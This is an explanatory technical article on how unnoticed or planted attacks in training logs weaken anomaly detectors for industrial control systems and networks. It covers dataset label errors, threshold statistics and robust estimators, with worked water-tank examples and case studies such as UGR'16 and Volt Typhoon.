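# Training anomaly detectors on data that may contain attacks

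## What does an anomaly detector learn from historical data?

An anomaly detector is a program that learns from past data how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when new data departs from that. Security teams use anomaly detectors on network traffic, and industrial plant operators use them on sensor readings. The main alternative is a signature-based system, which compares activity with patterns of known attacks and so can catch an attack only after somebody has seen and described it. An anomaly detector needs only a record of normal operation. But months of logs may contain attacks that nobody noticed, and a detector trained on those logs may learn to treat the attacks as normal.

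### From sensor readings to an alarm

Suppose a tank in a water-treatment plant has one pipe that fills it and another that drains it. Every second, a computer records three numbers: the inflow and the outflow in cubic metres per hour, and the change in water level over the past minute in millimetres. The tank's base measures two square metres, so an inflow of 2.4 with the outlet shut raises the level by 20 mm a minute. An outflow of 2.4 with the inlet shut lowers it by 20 mm a minute. With both pipes open at that rate, or both shut, the level stays the same.

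A detector can learn this relation from a month of records without anyone writing down the physics. For each new record, it calculates the level change implied by the two flows and compares it with the recorded change. The gap is the anomaly score, which measures how unusual the record is. Waves and sensor noise usually produce a gap of a millimetre or two, and about one normal record in a hundred has a gap above 5 mm. The operator sets the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, at 5 mm.

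Now an intruder freezes the level reading while the tank fills, hoping the tank will overflow. The record shows an inflow of 2.4, an outflow of 0 and a level change of 0. Each value turns up every day, but the combination does not. The gap between the expected and recorded level changes is 20 mm, which sets off the alarm. A more patient intruder who understates the rise by only 4 mm a minute stays under the threshold.

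*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) defines a detector as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, which is higher for more anomalous records. In real plants, these lists are long. Much of the research on industrial control systems (ICS), the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process, uses recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a testbed in Singapore where researchers recorded normal operation and staged attacks. For most of its detectors, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) used a cleaned version of SWaT with 449,919 records of 44 readings each. Attacks accounted for 54,621 of the records, or 12.14%.

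### What the main kinds of detector keep

Detectors retain different information from the training data, so they differ in what counts as far from normal. The settings in the last column come from the comparison of eleven detectors on SWaT.

| Family | What fitting produces | What gives a record a high score | Setting chosen by Ozbek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | A store of training records | A long distance to the closest stored records | Distance to the fifth-nearest record |
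| Local density (local outlier factor, LOF) | Stored records and the density around each | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 20 neighbours |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The few directions in which the data vary most | A large error when those directions alone rebuild the record | 90% of variance kept |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | A boundary around most training records | A position outside the boundary | About 1% of training records allowed outside |
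| Isolation forest | Many trees of random cuts through the data | Few cuts needed to separate it from the rest | 100 trees, 256 records each |
| Histogram (HBOS) | A count of common and rare values, column by column | Values that fall in sparsely filled bins | 10 bins per column |
| Autoencoder | A neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input | A large rebuilding error | Single records, or windows of 30 time steps |

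The choice of method determines whether the detector catches the frozen water level. A histogram method would miss it because it checks one column at a time, and all three values are common. A nearest-neighbour method would catch it. If each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the frozen record is half a unit from the closest normal operating state, while sensor noise moves normal records by only a few hundredths. PCA would also catch it, because the normal records lie close to a plane in three-dimensional space and the frozen record is well off that plane.

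The same comparison includes three less familiar methods. Cluster-based LOF groups the training data into clusters and scores a record by its cluster's size and its distance from a cluster. The minimum covariance determinant trims extreme records, estimates a centre from the rest, and measures a record's distance from that centre. Angle-based detection measures how much the angles between the other points vary when seen from a given point. They vary little from the edge of a cloud of points, because all the other points lie in roughly the same direction.

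### Four ways to train

In normal-only training, the developer fits the detector to data presumed to contain no attacks. The method treats everything in the training set as normal behaviour, so it depends on somebody having kept the attacks out. Ozbek and colleagues trained all their detectors this way, but they used attacks to set the threshold, choosing the value that gave the best results on a separate set of labelled records. An operator with no labelled attacks has to set the threshold from the scores of supposedly normal data, using a rule like the one for the tank.

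Fully unsupervised training uses unlabeled historical data, including any attacks it contains. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) defines the task as ranking. If a share ε of n records are anomalies, those records should receive the εn highest scores. With 10,000 records and ε at 1%, the 100 attacks should receive the 100 highest scores. This can work only if the attacks differ from the other records in some way the detector can measure.

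Semi-supervised training adds a few trusted labels to a large unlabelled archive. It depends on those labels being correct and on the labelled attacks having something in common with future ones. (Some papers use "semi-supervised" to mean training only on normal data, so the term is easy to misread.) Supervised training requires a label on every record, "normal" or "attack", and the model learns to separate the two classes. It can be very accurate on attacks like those in the archive, but there is no particular reason to expect it to recognise a new kind.

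Detector families aren't inherently tied to one training regime. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* lists isolation forests, LOF, one-class SVMs, nearest-neighbour methods and PCA as methods that don't need clean training data, and deep one-class and reconstruction networks, including autoencoders, as methods that do. This is a fair account of how people usually apply them but a poor guide to which ones tolerate contaminated training data, since nearest-neighbour and local-density detectors were among the most fragile in the SWaT comparison.

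### Contamination, label noise and poisoning

Contamination is the presence of attack records in training data treated as normal, whether by accident or by design. The usual way to write it down is as a mixture of two sources:

P = (1 − ε) P_normal + ε P_attack

Here P is the distribution the training records come from, P_normal is the distribution for normal operation, P_attack is the distribution for attacks, and ε is the attacks' share. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), as ε grows, the model becomes biased towards the anomalous regions and separates normal from anomalous records less well.

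The contamination ratio is the share of the final training set that consists of attack records. Experiments often report a slightly different number. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, express their "budget" as a percentage of the clean training set before attack records are added. For most of their detectors, that set holds roughly 276,700 normal records, so a 10% budget adds about 27,700 attack records, which make up 9.09% of the enlarged set. The difference is negligible at 1% but would be large at 50%, where the contamination ratio would be one third.

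Label noise means wrong labels in a labelled training set. It is asymmetric when most of the errors go in one direction. This is to be expected in security data, because attacks that nobody noticed are labelled as normal. Even some public research datasets contain mislabelled records. Contamination in an archive meant to hold only normal data is much the same error, except that including a record implicitly labels it "normal".

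Poisoning is deliberate contamination, meant to weaken the detector or steer it. For example, an intruder might plant records in the training logs so that next month's break-in will look familiar. Logs that merely contain an old break-in nobody noticed are contaminated but not poisoned.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the tank's detector runs on a test stretch of 10,000 records, of which 100 belong to attacks and 9,900 are normal. The results depend on the threshold:

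| Threshold | Attack records that raise an alarm | Normal records that raise an alarm | Precision | Recall | False-negative rate | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 5 mm | 80 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 3 mm | 95 | 990 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At 5 mm the detector raises 200 alarms, and 80 of them are real. Precision, the share of alarms that are attacks, is 80/200 = 0.40. Recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, is 80/100 = 0.80, and the false-negative rate is the remaining 0.20. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't get a good F1-score by raising an alarm for everything.

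Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the records correctly, compared with 98.6% for this detector at 5 mm.

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of normal records that raise an alarm, as the threshold moves from high to low. The three thresholds give the points (0.002, 0.50), (0.012, 0.80) and (0.10, 0.95). The area under straight lines joining these points, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is about 0.96. This is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 0.5 if the detector assigned scores at random.

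At 5 mm, three in five alarms are false, even though the AUC is 0.96. Normal records outnumber attacks by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on normal records produces many false alarms. At one record a second, a false-positive rate of 1.2% produces about a thousand false alarms a day. AUC also hides a kind of failure that matters for contaminated data. All the scores can shift while the detector still ranks attacks above normal records, so the AUC hardly changes but the old threshold lets attacks through.

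### How intrusion detection came to assume clean data

Detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour goes back to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who proposed building statistical profiles of users and systems from a computer's audit records. Denning never said that the records had to be free of attacks, but Gates and Taylor (2006) point out in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that her proposal implies it, since the profiles would otherwise include attacks as expected behaviour.

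Later researchers met the requirement, or seemed to, in several ways. Many used a dataset from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that included simulated attack-free traffic. Barbará and colleagues, whose work Gates and Taylor review, built a clean set by keeping only the connections that fitted patterns common to three different days. This works if no attack lasts three days. Live traffic was harder to use. Taylor and another colleague had to screen it extensively to remove scans and other probes before training on it.

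Eleazar Eskin, then at Columbia University, tried to do without clean data altogether. The method of Eskin (2000), in *Anomaly Detection over Noisy Data Using Learned Probability Distributions*, treats the archive as a mixture, D = (1 − λ)M + λA. Most records come from a majority distribution M, which the program estimates from the data, and a small share λ come from an anomalous distribution A, typically a uniform one in which every possible record is equally likely. All records start out in M. The program then asks of each record x how much better the mixture would explain the data if x moved to A. Leaving aside the small effect of re-estimating M, the gain in log-likelihood is

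log(λ / (1 − λ)) + log(P_A(x) / P_M(x))

and if the gain is large enough, x counts as an anomaly and leaves the normal set.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible kinds of record, so that P_A(x) is 0.001, and λ is 0.01. The gain is then positive only when P_M(x) is below about 0.00001, meaning that M produces such a record less than once in 100,000. A record that appears only once in a very large archive easily meets this condition. But an attack that repeats until it fills 1% of the archive has a P_M(x) of about 0.01, which is 1,000 times the threshold, so it stays among the normal records.

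A companion paper, *Detecting Errors within a Corpus using Anomaly Detection*, gives some idea of how well this works in practice, though on text. Eskin ran the test on 1.25 million words of newspaper text that had been tagged by hand with parts of speech, and language researchers judged samples of the words it flagged. Of the cases they could decide, 69% were real tagging errors among the 1,000 most suspicious words, and 44% were among the 4,000 most suspicious. Eskin also noted that the test would miss inconsistent tagging that ran through a large part of the text, because such tagging wouldn't look unusual.

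Most unsupervised detectors share the two assumptions behind this method, that attacks are rare and that they look different from normal activity. Gates and Taylor questioned both, along with seven other assumptions they found in research on network detectors. As evidence that attacks are not always rare, they cite a day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses. These computers made some 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. To challenge the assumption that attacks look different, they cite experiments in which researchers found a detector's blind spots and modified an attack to fit inside them.

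The first of these objections depends on counting scans as attacks, which some organisations do and others don't. It also applies only partly to plants, where the process data are far more repetitive than internet traffic. The second applies well to plants, because an intruder who understands the process can keep every reading within its usual range, as with the frozen water level. Attacks also aren't rare in every plant dataset, and they make up about one in eight of the SWaT records because the researchers staged them.

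In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so well in other fields but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. Two of their answers were the lack of training data and the harm that errors cause. Recommending the wrong book does an online shop little harm, but a false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage.

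## How do unrecorded attacks get into operational logs and datasets?

Some attacks end up in supposedly normal data because nobody noticed them. Others end up there because the record of when they happened was lost as the data moved from the plant to the training file.

### Intruders nobody noticed

An operator who trains a detector on last year's logs may be including the activity of an intruder nobody noticed. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States and four allied countries published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The advisory describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the agencies attribute to the Chinese state, broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The US agencies saw signs that the group had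 kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

Its methods are especially awkward for anomaly detectors. The intruders log in with stolen but valid accounts and use the administration tools installed on the victim's machines. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that they wouldn't set off alerts. Once inside, they do very little. In one organisation they probably copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. A detector trained on those logs would have had the copying in its training data more than once, each time under what looked like an administrator's account. The intruders also deleted selected log entries, which makes it harder for an analyst to label the attack records later.

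One victim of Volt Typhoon has spoken publicly: Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility serving two towns in Massachusetts. According to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), the utility noticed the intrusion before Thanksgiving 2023, and investigators later found that the group had been inside since February. Dragos, the security company that helped the utility, reports in *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* that the intruders were moving from machine to machine through file-sharing and remote-desktop connections, close to the equipment that controls the grid. If the utility had trained a network detector that October on the previous six months of traffic, every day of the training data would have fallen within the intrusion.

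The utility's sensor readings may still have been accurate. An intruder who copies passwords and reads documents leaves traces in login and network logs but doesn't alter the readings for tank levels and voltages. Volt Typhoon reached a control system in one confirmed case and was in a position to reach a second, but the advisory mostly describes preparation for later disruption. The five-year figure is therefore strong evidence against assuming that an organisation's network logs are free of attacks, but much weaker evidence about its process data.

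Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days. They installed it on network appliances, which can't run ordinary security software.

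The two-week median covers both ransomware gangs, who want the victim to notice them, and spies, who don't. It also leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found yet. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, which Kutscher raises as a problem for investigators, who can no longer see how the intruder got in. It is equally a problem for anyone training a detector, because if an intruder has been inside for 400 days and the company has 90 days of logs, it has no records from before the break-in.

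In a red-team exercise, the attackers know exactly when they broke in, so intrusions that the defenders miss can still be counted. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes two such exercises, in which CISA's own staff played the attackers. One organisation's security team isolated the affected machines within minutes. The other never detected the breach, although the compromise was complete, so its staff would have had no reason to doubt their logs or leave that period out of a training set. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

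### Between the plant and the training file

Even a known attack can end up in data treated as normal. Plant operators keep sensor readings in a database called a historian, and a training set typically combines exports from it with alarm logs, operators' notes and the output of preprocessing scripts. Ozbek and colleagues, whose SWaT experiments were used earlier to compare detectors, list several ways this can happen: labels may be missing, attack intervals may not line up with the readings, exports may be merged carelessly, and tampering or software faults may change stored values. They present these as plausible causes and don't estimate how common each one is.

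Misaligned timestamps can leave attack records in the normal data. Suppose an intruder freezes the water tank's level reading from 14:00 to 14:20, which produces 1,200 attack records at one record a second. The security team's clock runs five minutes fast, so its incident report lists the attack as running from 14:05 to 14:25. An analyst who cuts out that interval leaves the first 300 attack records in the normal data and throws away 300 good ones. If the historian keeps Singapore time and the incident report uses UTC, the cut misses by eight hours and all 1,200 attack records stay in.

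Even with perfect clocks, whoever writes the labels has to decide whether an attack includes the time the system takes to recover. When the intruder stops manipulating the reading, the tank may be close to overflowing, and the pumps may run in unusual combinations until the level is back to normal.

Merging datasets can restore attacks that someone has removed. For example, an engineer exports the logs from January to March and removes a known attack on 10 February. A colleague exports the same logs for a maintenance study and removes nothing. A script that combines the two files and drops duplicate rows will put the attack back.

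Stored values can also be false from the start. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) describes intruders at American water utilities who could change the values shown on operators' screens. A historian fed from the same source would store the false values as ordinary readings. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) names misconfigured equipment as another cause. Output from misconfigured equipment isn't an attack, so it isn't contamination in the strict sense, but it can widen what a detector learns to treat as normal in the same way.

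Network archives are too big for people to label by hand, so researchers run existing detectors and blacklists over them and treat whatever is left as normal. Any attack those tools miss counts as normal traffic.

### The botnet in UGR'16

Unrecorded attacks got into UGR'16, a public dataset from the University of Granada. Researchers recorded the traffic of a medium-sized internet provider from March to June 2016 as training data. In July and August they recorded the same network while launching their own attacks, as test data. The dataset holds almost 17 billion flows, each a summary of one connection. The researchers labelled the flows using detection methods available at the time, which found spam campaigns and several kinds of scanning, and also marked traffic from blacklisted addresses.

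The tools missed a botnet, a group of infected computers under common control. García Fuentes, a doctoral student at Granada, found it in the June data and reported it in a 2021 thesis, five years after the recording. *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* (Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the same research group then traced it back to the last days of May. Their evidence was that traffic on IRC, a chat protocol the botnet used, rose considerably from late May to mid-June, and that a detector got much worse when they added May to its training data.

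The detector was KitNET, the core of a network intrusion detector called Kitsune. KitNET divides the columns of its input among several small autoencoders, each of which learns to rebuild its share. A final autoencoder combines their reconstruction errors into one anomaly score. Medina-Arco and colleagues gave it 134 counts for every minute of traffic, such as the number of flows using a particular port or protocol. They removed all labelled attacks from the training months, so any attacks left were ones the labelling had missed. They trained KitNET on one, two and three months of data, and tested each version on July and August.

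| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1-score | Botnet attacks detected | Denial-of-service attacks detected | Port scans detected (SCAN44) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 17% | 75% | 0.27 | 4% | 34% | 51% | about 0.95 |
| March and April | 66% | 90% | 0.76 | 74% | 64% | 72% | about 0.95 |
| March to May | 23% | 87% | 0.36 | 1% | 56% | 57% | 0.89 |

Adding the May data cut recall from 66% to 23% and botnet detection from 74% to 1%, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. This is about as close to a natural experiment as the field has, because nobody planted the botnet or knew about it when the labels were released.

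The pattern fits contamination well. The training data had gained botnet traffic, and botnet detection almost disappeared, while detection of denial-of-service attacks and port scans fell by 8 and 15 percentage points. The AUC fell too, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the drop. The time gap between training and testing doesn't easily explain it either. May is closer to July than March is, so one would expect it to resemble the test months more.

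But May added a whole month of other traffic along with the botnet. When trained on March alone, KitNET detected only 4% of the botnet attacks, although nobody has reported a botnet in the March data, so low detection can evidently occur without one in the training data. Part of the reason is probably that the March data covered only about two weeks. The dates given in the paper for later experiments imply that recording started around 18 March, and KitNET needed about 20 days of data before its results improved markedly. The AUC for March was already about 0.95, so the detector ranked attacks well but missed them because the threshold was too high. Removing only the suspect minutes from May and retraining would separate the effect of the botnet from that of the other traffic much better than removing the whole month.

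### Searching for a clean stretch

Medina-Arco and colleagues then built a general procedure for finding hidden attacks and choosing better training data. It assumes that if the labels are right, models trained on equally long stretches of the archive should do about equally well on the same test. A stretch that produces a much worse model is therefore worth examining more closely.

The procedure first sets the length of the training window. It trains KitNET on the first two days of the archive and measures its F1-score and AUC on the July and August data. Then it adds a day to the window and repeats, stopping after ten rounds without improvement. On UGR'16 this took 50 rounds, and the best window was 40 days long. The procedure then slides a 40-day window through the archive one day at a time, training and testing a new model at each of 58 positions. Trying every possible start and length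 would be more thorough, but the number of models would grow with the square of the number of days.

The earliest window gave the best results. The overall F1-score had halved to 0.32 when the window reached 19 May, and it fell to a low of 0.08 when the window ended on 29 May. The F1-score for botnet attacks fell at the same time, which the researchers took as a hint that the botnet was already active on 19 May, earlier than the late-May start they had first identified.

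In the first stage, however, performance dropped by more than 15% as soon as the growing window reached 3 May, more than two weeks before that date. Medina-Arco and colleagues say this could be another undetected attack or just unusual legitimate traffic, and the procedure can't distinguish between the two. The drop also complicates the second stage, because every 40-day window after the first contains either 3 May or the last days of May, and many contain both. The first window may have performed best because it was the only one to avoid both, so it is hard to say how much of the loss in performance came from the botnet.

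A bigger weakness is that the procedure needs labelled test data. It scores every window by how well the resulting model finds attacks in July and August. This is possible only because the Granada team launched those attacks and knew when they took place. An operator who suspects that last year's logs are contaminated has no such labels. The test attacks also determine what the search can find. It exposed a hidden botnet because the test contained botnet attacks. If the training months had instead contained a slow theft of data, and the test had contained nothing like it, the scores might not have changed.

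The best model's score is also inflated, because the search tried more than a hundred models on the same two months of test data and kept the one that scored highest. To measure how well that model works, an operator would need more labelled data that wasn't used to choose it. The procedure did, however, succeed in pointing an analyst towards suspicious weeks.

### Wrong labels in a laboratory dataset

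Datasets can contain many mistakes even when researchers stage every attack themselves. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity staged the attacks in CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used intrusion datasets, which covers five days of simulated office traffic and attacks in more than 2.8 million flows. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw packets and rebuilt or relabelled over 20% of the flows.

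Many of the errors began with the program that groups packets into flows. A connection over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, normally ends when both sides have sent a closing signal, but the program closed the flow after the first signal. The few packets that followed became a separate, meaningless flow, and these leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. When a leftover timed out, the program could also record the next flow with its source and destination swapped. The labels depended on those addresses and on the time, so a swapped attack flow could be labelled "benign". Anyone who trained a detector on the benign flows would have trained it on those attacks too. The published attack times were also imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them to reproduce the labels.

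The original team also made the opposite error, labelling everything that passed between attacker and victim during an attack as malicious, even if it carried no data. In the botnet attack, for example, the controller refused two out of three connections from infected machines. Engelen and colleagues marked such empty flows as "attempted" attacks and counted them as benign in their tests.

They then trained a random forest, a supervised classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each version of the data:

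| F1-score for | Original data | Flows rebuilt | Empty attack flows relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (very few test flows) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| All classes, weighted by size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average stayed at 0.99 throughout because benign traffic and a few huge attack classes dominate it. The errors would have looked harmless to anyone who checked only that average.

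The botnet score jumped because refused connections were no longer labeled as attacks, which made the labels more consistent but also made the task easier. Rebuilding the flows, which corrected the plain mistakes, lowered the score slightly. The relabeling is reasonable for a classifier that sees one flow at a time. It could be a bad choice for normal-only training, because it would put about 1,470 attempts by infected computers to reach their controller among the benign flows, and an operator would want to know about those attempts. Excluding them from both classes would be safer.

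Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found further errors in how attacks were staged and labelled in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and published a corrected version. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* describes flaws in the packet capture and reports that detection results differ significantly once those flaws are fixed. Outside this family of datasets, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) report errors and imprecise official labels in OpTC, a large collection of network and computer logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

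### Labels in the water datasets

The known labelling mistakes in industrial datasets are smaller. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) ran their testbeds themselves, so they knew when each attack began. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* dataset has seven days labelled as normal operation, followed by four days with 41 attacks, all recorded from 51 sensors and actuators.

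A typing error left 37 SWaT records labelled "A ttack", with a stray space. A 2021 correction to Inoue's *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) explains that some lines of the team's code treated these records as normal, while others treated them as neither normal nor attack. Correcting the mistake changed the results only slightly, as one would expect with fewer than one record in ten thousand affected. The same bug could have been serious in a dataset where a whole attack was mislabelled this way. Counting the distinct values in the label column would catch it in seconds.

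WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same university, needed larger corrections. Its recordings cover 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the plant was unstable for parts of the run, and in December 2019 the team removed the affected readings. The team also added a file labeling every record from the attack period and corrected the dates in its table of attacks. Researchers who used the earlier release may have trained on unstable operation as if it were normal, and those who took labels from the table may have marked the wrong periods as attacks. Results from the two releases aren't directly comparable, so a paper that uses WADI should state which one it used.

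BATADAL, a competition in detecting attacks on a simulated water network, provided two training sets. One contained only normal operation. The other contained attacks, but the organisers labelled only some of them, so a competitor who treated every unlabelled hour as normal would have trained on attacks. The second set is closer to what a real operator has, which is a few confirmed incidents and a long stretch of data that nobody is sure about.

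## Why does an attack in the training data go undetected later?

A detector that has trained on an attack can miss the next one because training has lowered the anomaly score it gives such attacks or raised its threshold above that score.

Attack records in the training data can make a later attack look more normal and normal operation look less so. Suppose a water tank's detector uses least squares to fit a straight line relating the change in water level to the net inflow. The clean training records are split evenly among four states: filling, draining, both pipes open and both shut. Trained on these records alone, the detector predicts a rise of 20 mm a minute during filling. Now suppose 10% of the training records come from an old attack in which an intruder froze the level reading while the tank filled. Those records lower the predicted rise to 15 mm a minute. A new frozen record then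 differs from the prediction by 15 mm a minute instead of 20, while a normal filling record, which used to fit almost exactly, differs by 5.

A gap of 15 mm would still set off an alarm at the old 5 mm threshold, but so would about half of all genuine filling records. If the operator instead sets the threshold so that 1% of the training records exceed it, the threshold is slightly above 15 mm, because one training record in ten now has a gap of about 15 mm. About nine in ten frozen records then pass.

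In terms of probability densities, which measure how common records near a value x are, the training data follow

p_ε(x) = (1 − ε) p0(x) + ε p1(x)

where p0 describes normal records, p1 describes attacks and ε is the contamination ratio. A detector that scores records by their rarity should learn p0 but learns p_ε instead. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and attack readings cluster tightly around 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In clean data a reading of 10 practically never occurs. At a contamination ratio of 1%, the density there is about 0.04, the same as at a normal reading of 2.1. No threshold on that score can catch the attack without also flagging the 3% of normal readings that lie further than 2.1 from zero.

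Ozbek and colleagues kept the data for setting thresholds clean throughout, so the losses they measured on SWaT come mostly from distorted scores rather than from badly set thresholds. They acknowledge that this may understate the damage when the same attacks also get into the threshold data.

### How attacks raise the threshold

A common rule raises an alarm at the mean plus three standard deviations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 paper by Leys and colleagues, who found that researchers still widely used this kind of rule to find outliers, although outliers distort both numbers. Take normal readings from N(0,1) again, and let every attack read exactly 10. The contaminated data have a mean of 10ε and a variance of (1 − ε)(1 + 100ε), which gives the thresholds in the middle column:

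| Contamination ratio | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 17.0 | 6.1 |

The threshold passes 10 at a contamination ratio of 9.1%, and above that ratio the attacks raise no alarm. A more extreme attack value also raises the standard deviation, so its distance from the mean always stays below √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the contamination ratio. This limit is exactly 3 at a ratio of 10%, so an attack that always produces the same reading could fill a tenth of the archive with values of a million and still not cross the three-standard-deviation threshold.

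The last column uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation on a bell curve. At a ratio of 10%, the median moves only to 0.14 and the MAD to 1.14, which puts the threshold at about 3.6. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) compares such estimates by their breakdown value, the smallest share of records that would have to be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is about 50% for the median and the MAD, and effectively zero for the mean and the standard deviation, since one extreme value is enough. A high breakdown value doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. At a ratio of 30%, the robust threshold has doubled, and an attack reading of 5 would go undetected. On clean bell-shaped data, the median is also less precise than the mean.

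In a small sample, even a single bad value can go undetected. Rousseeuw and Hubert take five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3, and misplace the decimal point in one so that it reads 63.1. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is under their cutoff of 2.5. No value in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, or 1.79 for five measurements, so the cutoff can't flag any value in a sample this small. When the median and MAD replace the mean and standard deviation, the same value scores 1,277.5.

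Many operators instead set the threshold at a percentile, for example so that 1% of the training records would raise an alarm. If 2% of the training records are attacks and they have the highest scores, the threshold falls at the median attack score, and half of all later attacks of the same kind go undetected. In general, if such attacks make up a share ε of the training records and the threshold is set to flag a share α, the detector catches a share α/ε of later ones when ε is larger than α. When ε is smaller, as with 0.5% attacks and a 1% alarm rate, the threshold lies among the normal records and every attack raises an alarm.

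Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a more general result. They set the threshold on a reference sample kept apart from the training data, containing n0 normal records and n1 attacks. For a target false-positive rate α, they show that

actual false-positive rate ≤ α − (n1 / (n0 + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of the reference attacks that score at or below the threshold. With 9,800 normal records, 200 attacks that all outscore them and α at 1%, F is about one half and the bound is close to zero, as in the percentile example. If the attacks score lower than most normal records, F approaches 1 and the bound rises above α, so contamination could then increase false alarms.

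Their experiments isolate the threshold's effect because every method uses the same detector, trained on contaminated data, and only the reference sample varies. Across six image datasets with a 1% target, removing all the outliers from that sample multiplied the number of outliers detected by 1.17 at 1% contamination, 1.55 at 3% and 1.96 at 5%. With a 3% target and 5% contamination, the factor was 1.45. Detection fell more gradually with contamination than in the percentile example, presumably because many outliers scored no higher than normal images did.

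When attacks made up 5% of the reference data and the target false-positive rate was 1%, the actual rate was only 0.4%. The attacks had pushed the threshold too high, but an operator who saw fewer false alarms than planned might conclude that the detector was working well.

### Masking and swamping

In statistics, masking occurs when outliers distort a fitted model so much that it no longer detects them. Swamping is the opposite error, in which the distortion makes normal records look like outliers. The frozen tank readings caused both by pulling the fitted line toward the attack and away from normal filling records.

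One outlier can also mask an unrelated one. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines a record as masked if it stands out only after another is deleted. Suppose an archive has 98 readings from N(0,1), one of 10 and one of 100. A rule that flags readings more than three standard deviations above the mean has a threshold of about 31, so it flags only the reading of 100. Once an analyst removes that reading, the threshold falls to 4.3 and the rule flags the reading of 10. In a network archive, a huge port scan could hide a modest theft of data in the same way.

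Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example using real data on a cluster of 47 stars. Light intensity rises with surface temperature for most of the stars, but four giants are cool and bright. A least-squares line fitted to all 47 slopes downwards, and the giants lie no further from it than some ordinary stars do, so an analyst looking only at the distances would miss them. In another example, three dinosaurs among 28 animal species stretch the ellipse that describes normal combinations of body and brain weight, so that the dinosaurs lie near its edge. They lie well outside an ellipse fitted to the most compact part of the data.

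*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports simulations in which masking was more of a problem when the outliers were densely clustered. This is a concern for industrial plants, where a sensor reports every second and a single attack can leave hundreds of nearly identical records.

### Detectors that compare a record with its neighbours

The nearest-neighbour detector that Ozbek and colleagues used scores a record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record. Five near-copies of an attack are therefore enough to make the next copy look normal, however large the training set is. At one record a second, an attack with steady readings produces five near-copies in five seconds. Random sampling helps a little. Ozbek and colleagues trained this detector on 50,000 records drawn from a pool of about 276,700 normal ones. The pool would need to contain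 about 28 near-copies, or 28 seconds of the attack, for the sample to include five on average.

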